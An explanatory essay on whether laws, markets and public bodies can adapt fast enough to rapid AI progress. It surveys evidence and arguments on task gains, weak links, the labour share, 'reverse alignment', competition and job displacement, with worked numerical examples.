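# Can institutions keep up with rapid AI progress? Productivity gains and broad prosperity

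## The steps from AI capability to broad prosperity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve from month to month, while laws, schools, tax systems and the way firms organise work usually take years to change, and sometimes decades. Economists, political scientists and some AI developers therefore ask whether societies can adapt quickly enough to use these systems safely, and whether the extra output AI makes possible will raise most people's incomes or only a few people's.

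The question of whether institutions can keep up arises now because recent progress has been so fast. Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, point to data released by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on models that have begun to help build their own successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, access to internal data. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. A legislator who wants to know how fast the technology is moving can therefore read METR's conclusion but not much of the reasoning behind it. METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen the evidence,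 were very unsure how to interpret much of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that publicly available models are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer within hours. Weyl and colleagues think the episode exposed a widening gap between what AI can do and the institutions that have to govern and absorb it.

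Institutions are the laws, public bodies, markets and organisations through which a society makes decisions and divides income, including parliaments, courts, labour markets, trade unions and hospitals. Absorption means adapting institutions to a new technology so that people use it safely and its gains spread. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading scans has absorbed it only once it has also settled who is responsible for a missed tumour, retrained its radiologists and changed its appointment schedule so that more patients get a scan.

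### Capability, task gains, productivity and prosperity

Much of the confusion about AI and the economy comes from treating different quantities as the same. A background guide from Brookings (2026), a research institute in Washington, distinguishes the capability of models, the productivity of workers on particular tasks, and the productivity of a whole sector or economy. Who receives the gains is a further question.

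Capability is what a model can do, which researchers measure with tests. A task gain is the time saved or the improvement in quality when a worker uses the model on a piece of work. The best evidence on task gains comes from experiments in which some workers have the tool and others don't. Labour productivity is output per hour worked by employees and the self-employed, usually for a whole economy. Broad prosperity means rising living standards and security for most people, which is different from a rising average. If ten people earn 100 each and one of them moves up to 150, the average rises by 5% but the other nine gain nothing.

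Better models make gains on individual tasks more likely, those gains make higher productivity more likely, and higher productivity makes broad prosperity more likely. Each step can fail, for quite different reasons.

### Why a capable model may not save time

AI models that lead on tests can still fall short of what an employer expects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's own index of capabilities. These tasks come from one research group, so they are a narrow sample of the world's work.

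AI work that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee time. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to write a report. Asking a model for a draft takes 5 minutes and checking the draft takes 15, and one draft in three is so poor that the analyst has to write the report from scratch. The average report now takes 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If the same drafts take 40 minutes to check instead of 15, the average is 65 minutes and the analyst would do better without the model.

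*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is a theoretical paper about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. In it, Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the real limit on growth is the cost of having a person verify the work, which most models of an AI-driven economy leave out. This cost should limit growth most where only an expert can tell good work from bad, and much less where a program can check the answer, as in a lot of coding and mathematics.

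Experiments have found both gains and losses in productivity. Brookings cites a field study in which an AI tool raised the number of issues customer-support workers resolved per hour by 15% on average, with much larger gains for novices than for top performers. It also cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own software projects when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they had expected the tools to speed them up.

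That slowdown is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but reported in February that the data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many more programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too small. Their refusal also suggests that the tools had become more useful, although programmers' opinions are weak evidence because they badly misjudged the tools' effect in the first trial.

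### Why time saved may not raise output

The time AI saves by speeding up a task depends on how much of the working week that task takes up. If an accountant spends four hours of a forty-hour week on email and AI halves that time, the accountant saves two hours, or 5% of the week. Output rises only if those two hours go into something useful, which depends at least as much on the firm as on the accountant. *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost* (2026) lists several organisational factors that affect the outcome, including the firm's structure, its staff's abilities and their incentives to use the tool. For example, employees have little reason to report the time they save if they will be given more work for the same pay.

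Larger savings are limited by the steps AI does not speed up. Economists call these steps weak links, or O-rings, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An architect who can draw up plans for a housing estate in a day instead of a month still has to wait for the planning permit, and the number of houses built may not change at all. Similarly, computers invert matrices very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth inverting. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains from AI to come late because of weak links.

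Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's paper, goes through some of the arithmetic. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy. On the weak-links reasoning, free and unlimited software would increase output by about 2%, because production needs other things too. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In another of Jones's calculations, which is purely illustrative, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%.

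These results depend on the assumption that more of one input is a poor substitute for the others. That is reasonable for software as firms use it today, but less so as AI takes over more of the remaining work, because the relevant share of the economy is then no longer the 2% spent on software. Jones accepts this and thinks growth would speed up once machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links. A good part of the disagreement about AI and growth is therefore about how many weak links there are and how quickly they will disappear. Some of them are institutions. The planning permit in the architect's case, for example, is a legal procedure, and a better model will not shorten it unless somebody changes the procedure.

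Official statistics can also lag behind events. Firms that adopt a broad new technology spend heavily at first on training and reorganisation, so measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. A low reading in the early years is therefore not enough on its own to determine whether the gains are delayed or will never come.

### Why higher output may not raise most people's living standards

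If output per hour does go up, the extra income can reach ordinary households through higher pay, lower prices, income from shares and pensions, or taxes and public services. Any of these routes may deliver little. Lower prices, for example, depend on competition. If many firms can buy the same AI on similar terms, they undercut one another and customers keep much of the saving. Brookings reports a warning from competition regulators that a few companies may strengthen their hold on computing power, cloud services and data, which could limit how much of the gain is passed on.

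Weyl and colleagues describe a failure they call "productivity without prosperity", in which firms reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move. A clerk may lose a job at 52 and find a worse one at 54 while the country grows richer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds that higher productivity may not improve job quality or resilience either.

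Lives can also improve by more than output does. Conversable Economist gives health as an example. If AI helped researchers make progress against cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, the extra years of healthy life could matter more to people than any effect on economic growth. Nobody has yet shown this on a large scale, but the possibility is a reason not to treat income as the whole of prosperity.

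### A worked example of gains and shares

Arguments about who gains mostly rely on two measures, real compensation and the labour share. Real compensation is wages and benefits per hour, adjusted for consumer prices. US hourly compensation rose 4.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but only 0.7% after adjusting for consumer prices, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of businesses, buildings, machines and patents, called "owners" in this example.

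A hypothetical economy makes 100 units of goods. Workers receive 60 of them, a labour share of 60%, and owners receive 40. AI then raises output per hour by 10% while hours stay the same, so the economy makes 110 units. If pay per hour rises by 4%, workers receive 62.4 units, which is 56.7% of output.

The labour share has fallen by more than three percentage points, and workers are better off than before. Both statements are true. Of the 10 extra units, workers got 2.4 and owners got 7.6, which is a rise of 4% for workers and of 19% for owners. "Workers gain less than owners" describes this economy correctly, and "workers lose" does not. What would have to happen for workers to lose becomes clear if output stays at 110 and only the change in pay varies:

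| Change in pay per hour | Workers receive | Owners receive | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | 66 | 44 | 60% |
| Up 4% | 62.4 | 47.6 | 56.7% |
| None | 60 | 50 | 54.5% |
| Down 5% | 57 | 53 | 51.8% |

With hours fixed, the labour share falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than output per hour, but workers as a group lose only if pay per hour falls. If output per hour rises 10% and pay per hour rises by anything from zero to just under 10%, the labour share drops even though nobody's pay need go down. So a falling labour share is not enough to show that workers are poorer, and rising pay is not enough to show that they got a proportionate part of the gain.

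The example holds total hours fixed, which may make the outcome look better for workers than it would be. If hours fall by 5%, with the same rises in output and pay per hour, output is 104.5 units and workers receive about 59.3, less than the 60 they started with. Pay per hour is still up 4% and the labour share is still 56.7%, so neither measure shows that people who kept their hours gained while people who lost their jobs lost. Averages can also hide losses when hours don't change. If half the workforce gets 12% more and the other half, on the same starting pay, gets 4% less, average pay still rises by 4%. Judging whether prosperity is broad therefore requires employment figures and the spread of pay as well as the labour share.

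Views about AI and prosperity differ mainly over which of these links is likely to fail. One view is that institutions are falling behind AI, and that the gains will be smaller, riskier or narrower than they need to be unless societies invest in absorbing it. Another is that economies will adjust as they have before, slowly and with real hardship for some people along the way. A third is that the pace of adjustment matters less than bargaining power and ownership, which decide who gains.

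## The argument that institutions are falling behind AI

People have worried for at least a century that technology changes faster than the rules around it. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn called this problem "cultural lag", the delay between a change in material conditions and the changes in law, custom and organisation it calls for. *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* (Kim and Solovey, 2022) describes how Ogburn also applied the idea to jobs lost to machines.

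Ogburn's most detailed example was industrial accidents. Under American common law, an injured worker had to sue for negligence, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that another employee had caused the accident. These rules did little harm while most people worked on farms or with hand tools. Ogburn judged that by 1850 to 1870 factories and railways were injuring enough people to justify automatic compensation instead. Germany had such a scheme by 1884, but only five American states had one in force at the start of 1912, and forty did by 1920. Ogburn estimated that the law came between 45 and 65 years late. The delay clearly hurt workers, since New York insurers paid out on about one in eight reported injuries in the first decade of the twentieth century.

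The remedy was known for much of that time. Ogburn argued that the change was delayed partly because injured workers needed it but the whole society, including the people who would pay for it, had to approve it.

The economist Carlota Perez argues that each technological revolution takes about 50 to 60 years. In her account, finance leads the first phase, during which inequality rises, and the phase ends in a crash. A golden age that spreads the benefits follows if politicians understand what has to change. Her theory is hard to test because it rests on a handful of past revolutions, but the current argument about AI relies on the same condition about politicians.

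### A faster technology and the same legislatures

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. A bill written for one generation of models may therefore take effect when quite different ones are in use. Amodei thinks even the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

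He expects harm for two main reasons. First, he says the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has already put banks and critical infrastructure at risk, and he expects biological risks to follow. Second, he argues that workers displaced by earlier technologies found new jobs because the economy had time to create them, and that AI may move too quickly for that. He calls lasting job loss a decent possibility. Anthropic has published proposals for supporting employment.

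A month later, a group of economists made the point about speed more cautiously in a four-sentence statement, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced on 13 July. They say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They see risks that include large-scale job displacement and opportunities that include major gains in living standards. They therefore argue that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

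Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports that more than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, initially signed the warning, and that the number was approaching 2,000 within days. The laureates include Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder, and the signatories range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. Newsday reports that executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The four organisers are Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford; Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR; and Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic.

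The signatures show that a very wide range of economists think a rapid transformation is likely enough to prepare for. They are weak evidence that it will happen, and weaker evidence about what to build. Every prediction in the statement contains a "may" or a "could", and Axios attributes the broad support to the organisers keeping the text short and vague. Some signatories care more about the kind of AI than about its speed. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, signed because he wants developers to stop aiming at systems that replace people.

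### Reverse alignment

Weyl, Evans and White give the fullest version of the argument in their Noema paper. Weyl and White lead groups at Microsoft Research, and Evans is a professor at the University of Chicago and a researcher at Google. A coalition of 23 people from research, industry, government and philanthropy contributed, and it had grown to 27 by August.

Weyl and colleagues start by arguing that AI is advancing faster than institutions are adapting, and that only a tiny fraction of the money going into AI is spent on helping society adapt. Their most original claim is that even a perfectly aligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals compatible with human values, will disappoint or do serious harm in a society that is unprepared for it.

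Suppose, for example, that every tenant and landlord in a city has an honest, competent AI lawyer that is faithful to its client, so each can file a plausible claim in minutes. Although no AI has misbehaved, the housing court now has ten times as many cases and the same number of judges, and a family with an urgent eviction hearing waits a year.

The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a separate group of researchers, starts from a similar premise but worries about companies, states and markets whose aims conflict with human flourishing. Its members think AI will go wrong inside these institutions even if it is faithful to its operator, so an institution could be fully prepared for AI and still cause harm.

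Weyl and colleagues call the other half of the alignment problem "reverse alignment", which means creating and redesigning institutions, norms, skills and governance so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. They set out twelve "grand challenges", from privacy and education to the workplace and the labour market, and cite precedents from the Progressive Era to Taiwan's digital democracy. They argue that investment has to be coordinated because most of the challenges cross sectors. One challenge is proving online that you are a real person without revealing who you are. The cryptography for this largely exists, but it is of little use until the agencies that issue identity documents, anti-money-laundering regulators and the big platforms all accept it.

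The step from "society must adapt" to "society needs large, coordinated investment" is the weakest part of the argument. The housing court might cope by charging a small filing fee and setting a page limit, which would cost almost nothing, although a fee would deter poor tenants more than landlords. Weyl and colleagues don't estimate the cost of addressing any of the twelve challenges. They also concede that a similar earlier effort, the "smart cities" coalitions of officials, technologists and planners, mostly struggled to deliver.

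### The three predicted failures

The first failure Weyl and colleagues foresee is productivity without prosperity. They base this prediction on a 2021 article by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson about the productivity J-curve. The J-curve is a good reason to expect the gains from AI to come late, but it does not show that they will be narrowly shared.

Philippe Aghion, a winner of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offers a better reason to expect that. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?* reports a talk on the French government's AI commission, which Aghion co-chaired. He estimated that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, leaving output per hour about 7% higher than it would otherwise be. Information technology gave a similar boost in the 1990s, but the firms that mastered it first, such as Google, Amazon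 and Walmart, then grew so large that they discouraged new entrants. The rate at which Americans started new firms fell sharply after 2000, average mark-ups (the gap between a firm's prices and costs) rose, and productivity growth slowed even though the technology kept improving.

Aghion thinks AI could repeat this, since a few companies already dominate cloud computing and specialised chips. The commission recommends competition policy, investment in computing power for researchers and small firms, and teaching people to use AI from school onwards. The competition policy would include access to training data and would extend the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, to the whole AI supply chain. Aghion also warned that overregulation hurts start-ups more than large firms. The commission expected fewer than 5% of jobs to face a genuine risk of displacement, so one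 can believe that institutions are too slow without expecting mass unemployment.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu predict a second failure, execution without verification. They argue that the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of having a person check the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. As a result, machines can cheaply do a growing number of tasks that nobody can afford to check.

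A property company might, for example, let AI agents renegotiate ten thousand leases overnight. Its lawyers would need months to read them all, so the company reads a sample and signs the rest unread. This can be rational for the company, because it gets the savings immediately while tenants, insurers or a later owner bear the losses from many of the mistakes. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of people who can check AI's work well to shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI takes over.

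Their conclusion depends on humans continuing to do the checking. They argue that using AI to check AI gives false confidence, because the two may share the same blind spots. A theoretical model cannot settle how often that happens, which is an empirical question. One of their remedies, a law making companies pay for the damage their unchecked systems cause, is simpler than a grand challenge. It would give the property company a reason to read more leases.

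The third failure is capacity without constraint. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the "narrow corridor", an idea developed by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. Free societies survive in this corridor, where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Advanced AI could push a country out of it on either side, towards a despotic state or an absent one.

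Weyl and colleagues stress the danger of a despotic state. AI makes monitoring cheap and lets fewer people make more of the decisions. An agency that once needed five hundred inspectors to watch a city may need ten, and ten people are less likely to include one who refuses an improper order or tells a newspaper. The danger of an absent state matters as much for policy, because it calls for a different remedy. A government that is losing control needs more capacity, while one that is becoming despotic needs more restraint, so anyone who recommends "strengthening institutions" has to specify which ones.

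### When slow institutions do harm

Institutions can change more slowly than technology without causing harm. Phone cameras have improved enormously since 2005 while trespass law has hardly changed, but most people would not say trespass law is in crisis. Amodei grants that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

Calling an institution "behind" also assumes that everyone agrees where it should be. If a copyright law stops a company from training a model on novels without permission, the company sees the law as out of date, while the novelist sees it as doing its job. Ogburn admitted that whether an institution was well adapted could be a matter of opinion, and critics attacked cultural lag on this ground. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the concept stayed popular partly because it let social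 scientists take sides while looking impartial.

Weyl and colleagues open their paper with the US government's June order to Anthropic. This example fits the speed argument badly, because the government acted and the order had an almost immediate effect. If something went wrong, it was that the order was too blunt.

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, made the opposite complaint about "We Must Act Now", that its signatories want policymakers to act before they know what they are doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and he thinks the people who steered nuclear power destroyed it. Amodei has seen a milder form of the problem at Anthropic. He writes that with a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance effort would very likely go to requirements of little value, while some of the biggest risks would be missing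 from the list.

Korinek answers that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He had already argued in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that change could come faster than institutions can adapt and could erode trust in democracy. Whether he is right depends on whether a remedy takes longer to build than the warning allows. If a retraining system takes five years to set up, and job losses become clear only two years before they peak, a government that waits for clear evidence will have the system ready three years after the peak. If the system takes one year, waiting does little harm and lets the government learn what kind of retraining people need.

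The argument is strongest for institutions that take a long time to build and are useful even if the forecasts turn out wrong, such as better labour statistics or technical expertise inside government. It is weaker for detailed rules about risks that nobody can yet describe. Amodei's positions have roughly followed this division. In 2023 and 2024 he thought governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices and tests, but nothing more. He now wants mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside parties, because he thinks the risks have become definite enough to write rules for. He says this caution has left policy behind. Cochrane would presumably reply that acting earlier would have produced a bad law.

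### The spending comparison

Weyl and colleagues give no figures for their claim that adaptation receives a tiny fraction of what capability does. Spending on capability can be estimated roughly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up October guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets between $720 billion and $740 billion of capital spending in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). The total is too broad for the comparison because it includes Amazon's warehouses and the data centres that run existing models for customers, but it also leaves out other companies and researchers' salaries.

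There is no comparable total for spending on preparing institutions for AI. Weyl called social investment in adapting to AI "minimal" at an August event held by RadicalxChange, a foundation he started, according to its page *On Reverse Alignment*. RadicalxChange's invitation to the event, *Reverse Alignment* (2026), contrasted the "billions" that go into aligning AI with "almost nothing" for preparing institutions. Neither page gives a source for the amounts.

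The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the Alignment Project, an international fund the institute runs, at £27 million in total. The four companies spend that much in roughly half an hour. But the Alignment Project is a single fund, and AI companies also pay for their own alignment research.

Any estimate of spending on adaptation would depend almost entirely on what it counted. Governments worldwide spend far more than $740 billion a year on schools alone, and some of that money already goes into teaching people to use AI. If only programmes with "AI" in the title count, the total is tiny. Much of the other spending is hard to identify because firms that retrain staff or redesign processes around AI usually record the cost as ordinary wages and fees. This is one reason economists think official statistics miss a lot of this investment.

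Even an accurate ratio would not show how much to spend, because chips are expensive while changes to the law, however hard to pass, often cost little money. Incentives provide a better argument for more spending. A company that builds a stronger model can sell access to it, but one that trains a worker loses much of the benefit when the worker leaves, and nobody can charge for a better employment office or a faster court. Economists would expect markets to spend too little on such things whatever the ratio, though this does not establish whether the shortfall is a billion dollars or a hundred billion.

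The three lead authors all hold posts at Microsoft or Google, two of the four companies in Fitzgerald's total. This may affect which remedies they consider, though it does not make their argument wrong. One way to close the gap between AI and institutions is to slow AI down, but Weyl and colleagues write that they do not want to temper enthusiasm for what AI can do. They ask for a great deal of change from schools, courts, employers and governments, and rather less from the companies building the models. Amodei would ask more of these companies, including his own, by letting the government block the release of a model that outside testing finds too dangerous.

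## The argument that economies will adjust as they have before

Laws and schools lagged behind steam, electricity and computers too, and people in rich countries are still far better off than their great-grandparents were. Economists who start from this record expect AI to follow a similar course, with some workers losing out, perhaps for years, while prices fall and new jobs appear. Earlier generations often waited a long time for their share of the gains, but optimists have two reasons to expect a better transition this time. Rich countries now have safety nets and schools that Britain lacked in 1790, and AI may spread through workplaces slowly enough for these institutions to keep up.

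### How much growth to want

Michael Strain is a labour economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right research institute in Washington. In *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate, 2026), he starts by asking how fast a society should want productivity to grow, a question forecasters usually skip.

Strain calculates that growth of 3% a year, roughly the peak of the 1990s digital boom, would double American living standards in 24 years. At the 1.5% that followed the 2008 financial crisis, doubling would take 47 years. At the 5% or 6% he hopes AI will bring, it would take about 14 or 12 years by the same arithmetic. All these figures assume that living standards rise in step with output per worker, and much of the disagreement is about whether they do.

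Strain thinks the answer depends partly on a society's goals. It could aim for the highest total output, for fast income growth without a jump in poverty or long-term unemployment, or for making the worst outcome less bad. It also has to consider future generations. Many people in the American Rust Belt, the old manufacturing region around the Great Lakes, would probably have preferred slower growth over the past few decades. But everyone alive today benefits because nobody held back electrification.

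He concedes the critics' main point about pace, that faster technological change makes society less stable and makes it harder for laid-off workers to find new jobs. But he argues that the benefits of 5% or 6% growth would clearly outweigh the harms in advanced economies, because they have social safety nets and wide access to education. He thinks these institutions let the United States manage the information age relatively well, a judgement he calls controversial.

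The evidence for this is thin. American productivity growth peaked at about 3% in the period he relies on, so he is extrapolating to growth nearly twice as fast. He also observes that few people would choose to go back to the 1970s. That is surely right, but a person can prefer 2026 to 1975 and still think the country treated its steelworkers badly in between.

Earlier generations had to build the safety net that Strain describes, and they often did so late, as with the accident compensation that Ogburn studied. Strain believes that most of the necessary work is done, while Weyl, Evans and White believe that much of it has barely begun.

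Some of this disagreement is about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ over whether the gains will concentrate and whether displacement will correct itself without policy, and better data could help resolve both questions. They also differ over whether the transition is worth the harm to social stability, and data cannot settle how many plant closures a country should accept in exchange for faster income growth.

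### Why use may spread more slowly than capability

Strain's confidence would be easier to share if the change came gradually. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think it will. They call AI "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. They therefore expect it to transform the economy over decades.

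They distinguish four processes that people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society, which may require firms, habits and laws to change. Each process has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a jump in capability need not speed up the others.

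Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a car that learns by making mistakes can kill somebody. Hospitals had a similar problem with a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use to a doctor who is still deciding whether to treat the patient.

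Firms also slow the adoption of AI. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each has to find out for itself where AI fits. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures, largely because factories needed a new layout to benefit from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities improve rapidly. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that readers who had come to agree with them after a disappointing OpenAI release had probably misunderstood their argument. The news of late 2026 does not refute the forecast, because no mathematical proof or benchmark score can. To test it, researchers have to measure how much people use AI at work and what they use it for, which is harder than counting users.

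In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They took this as a sign of how slowly habits change. But they also reported that use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. So a change to the product removed a barrier that had seemed to come from users' habits. Product changes can probably remove some other barriers too, but probably not ones such as hospital liability.

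Their recent writing puts more weight on reform. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work, but that the jobs of the future will be radically different. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks. They still think human and organisational change sets the pace, and they describe existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs "serious reforms". They want to know, for example, whether clinical trials, which take years, could safely go faster if AI finds promising drugs quickly.

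Their original essay already called for stronger safety nets and for governments to compensate people who lose from automation, so they are not arguing that everything will sort itself out. They disagree with Weyl and colleagues mostly about how much time there is.

### How gains reach people without a special programme

Productivity gains reach people most directly through prices. Suppose a service costs $100 to provide, of which $60 is labour and $40 is everything else, including an ordinary return for the owner. If AI halves the labour cost to $30, the total cost falls to $70.

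The first firm to adopt AI could keep charging $100 and make an extra $30 on every sale, but it cuts its price to $95 to win more customers. A rival with the same software then charges $90. The price keeps falling until it gets close to $70, below which both firms would lose money. Buyers end up with most of the $30 without government intervention.

The outcome is different if one firm dominates. Suppose its rivals cannot get the software, or the data that makes it work, so their cost is still $100. The leader can charge $99, keep its customers and make an extra $29 on each sale. Even a firm with no rivals usually cuts its price somewhat, because lower costs make extra sales worthwhile. In the simplest textbook model, where sales rise in a straight line as the price falls, the firm passes on half of the saving. Counting the extra sales, it gets two-thirds of the combined gain and its buyers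 get one-third.

The $30 of labour cost was also workers' pay. If the cost fell because each sale now takes half the hours, sales would have to double to keep the same people fully employed. A 30% price cut might double sales of legal advice, which millions of Americans go without because they cannot afford it, but it is very unlikely to double sales of funerals, since the number of funerals depends on the number of deaths.

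The second route is new work. Buyers who save $30 on one thing can spend it on something else, which creates jobs, though perhaps in another town or for people with other skills. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automated work tends to lose value as it becomes cheap, so people move to tasks that machines do not yet do. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they have done it. Truck drivers already secure loads, carry out inspections, repair their trucks and deal with customers and paperwork, and most of this is harder to automate than steering on a motorway.

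This is the least certain of the three routes. Past economies created new work, but nobody planned it and few people predicted what it would be, so the argument relies on the pattern continuing. Even if it does, the new jobs may pay less than the old ones.

Tax is the third route. If a government collects 30% of output and output rises from 100 to 110, revenue rises from 30 to 33 without any change in tax rates. The extra 3 can fund hospitals, pensions or tax cuts. Revenue grows by less if the new income is mostly profit and the country taxes profits more lightly than wages.

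Governments can also spend the revenue they expect from AI before it arrives. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, added a productivity gain from AI to its baseline for the first time. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, warns against relying on this gain. It argues that the recent rise in productivity looks more like the result of firms shedding workers they had held on to since 2020 and 2021 than an effect of technology. If that is right, a government that has already promised the extra revenue will have to borrow or cut spending.

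### If AI moves too fast

All three routes take time, and a laid-off clerk needs an income before new occupations appear. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Amodei thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. Korinek goes further and thinks labour may become optional for the economy, which would end the historical pattern of new work.

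Rapid job losses can do damage even if the economy eventually adjusts as it has before. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models retraining as a queue. Suppose a country can retrain 1,000 people a year and AI displaces 4,000. If the job losses are spread evenly over four years, there is no backlog. If they all happen in one year, 3,000 people are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait three years. Some will give up and claim disability benefits or retire early. Those who do retrain enter the same occupations at about the same time and push down pay there, which makes retraining even less worth the wait.

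In Levy Yeyati's model, AI eventually replaces the same amount of labour however fast it spreads. When the main phase of adoption takes 14.6 years, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, a benchmark he takes from data on displaced workers. When it takes 4.4 years, 26% do. The results depend on assumptions about retraining capacity, so they are not forecasts, but they show that the speed of adoption matters a good deal.

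Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward. Levy Yeyati calculates that output per hour must end up at least 7.2% higher to justify the rush, or 12% higher if the free time of people who stop working is given no value. At Strain's 5% or 6% a year, output per hour would pass the lower threshold in about two years and the higher one within four. Aghion's estimate of about 7% over a decade falls just short of the lower threshold. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's figure of 1.5% by 2035, which Fortune (2026) reports, is far below it, though it uses a slightly different measure of productivity. So rushing to adopt AI could do more good than harm if AI is as productive as Strain hopes, and do net harm if its effects are modest.

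The calculation gives displaced workers no extra weight, so the result can be "worthwhile" even if a quarter of them never work again. The model also complicates Strain's point about safety nets, because disability insurance and early retirement protect people's incomes but are also how people leave the labour force. Support for people who are still looking for work seems to have the opposite effect. Levy Yeyati cites evidence that longer unemployment benefits kept more Americans in the labour force while barely changing how quickly they found jobs. Expanding retraining to the most generous capacity he considers also lowers the productivity gain needed from 7.2% to 3.4%.

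Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that a 4.4-year transition is implausible. Job figures so far are consistent with their view. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers whose occupations are most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. These figures are of little use for predicting what happens if adoption speeds up.

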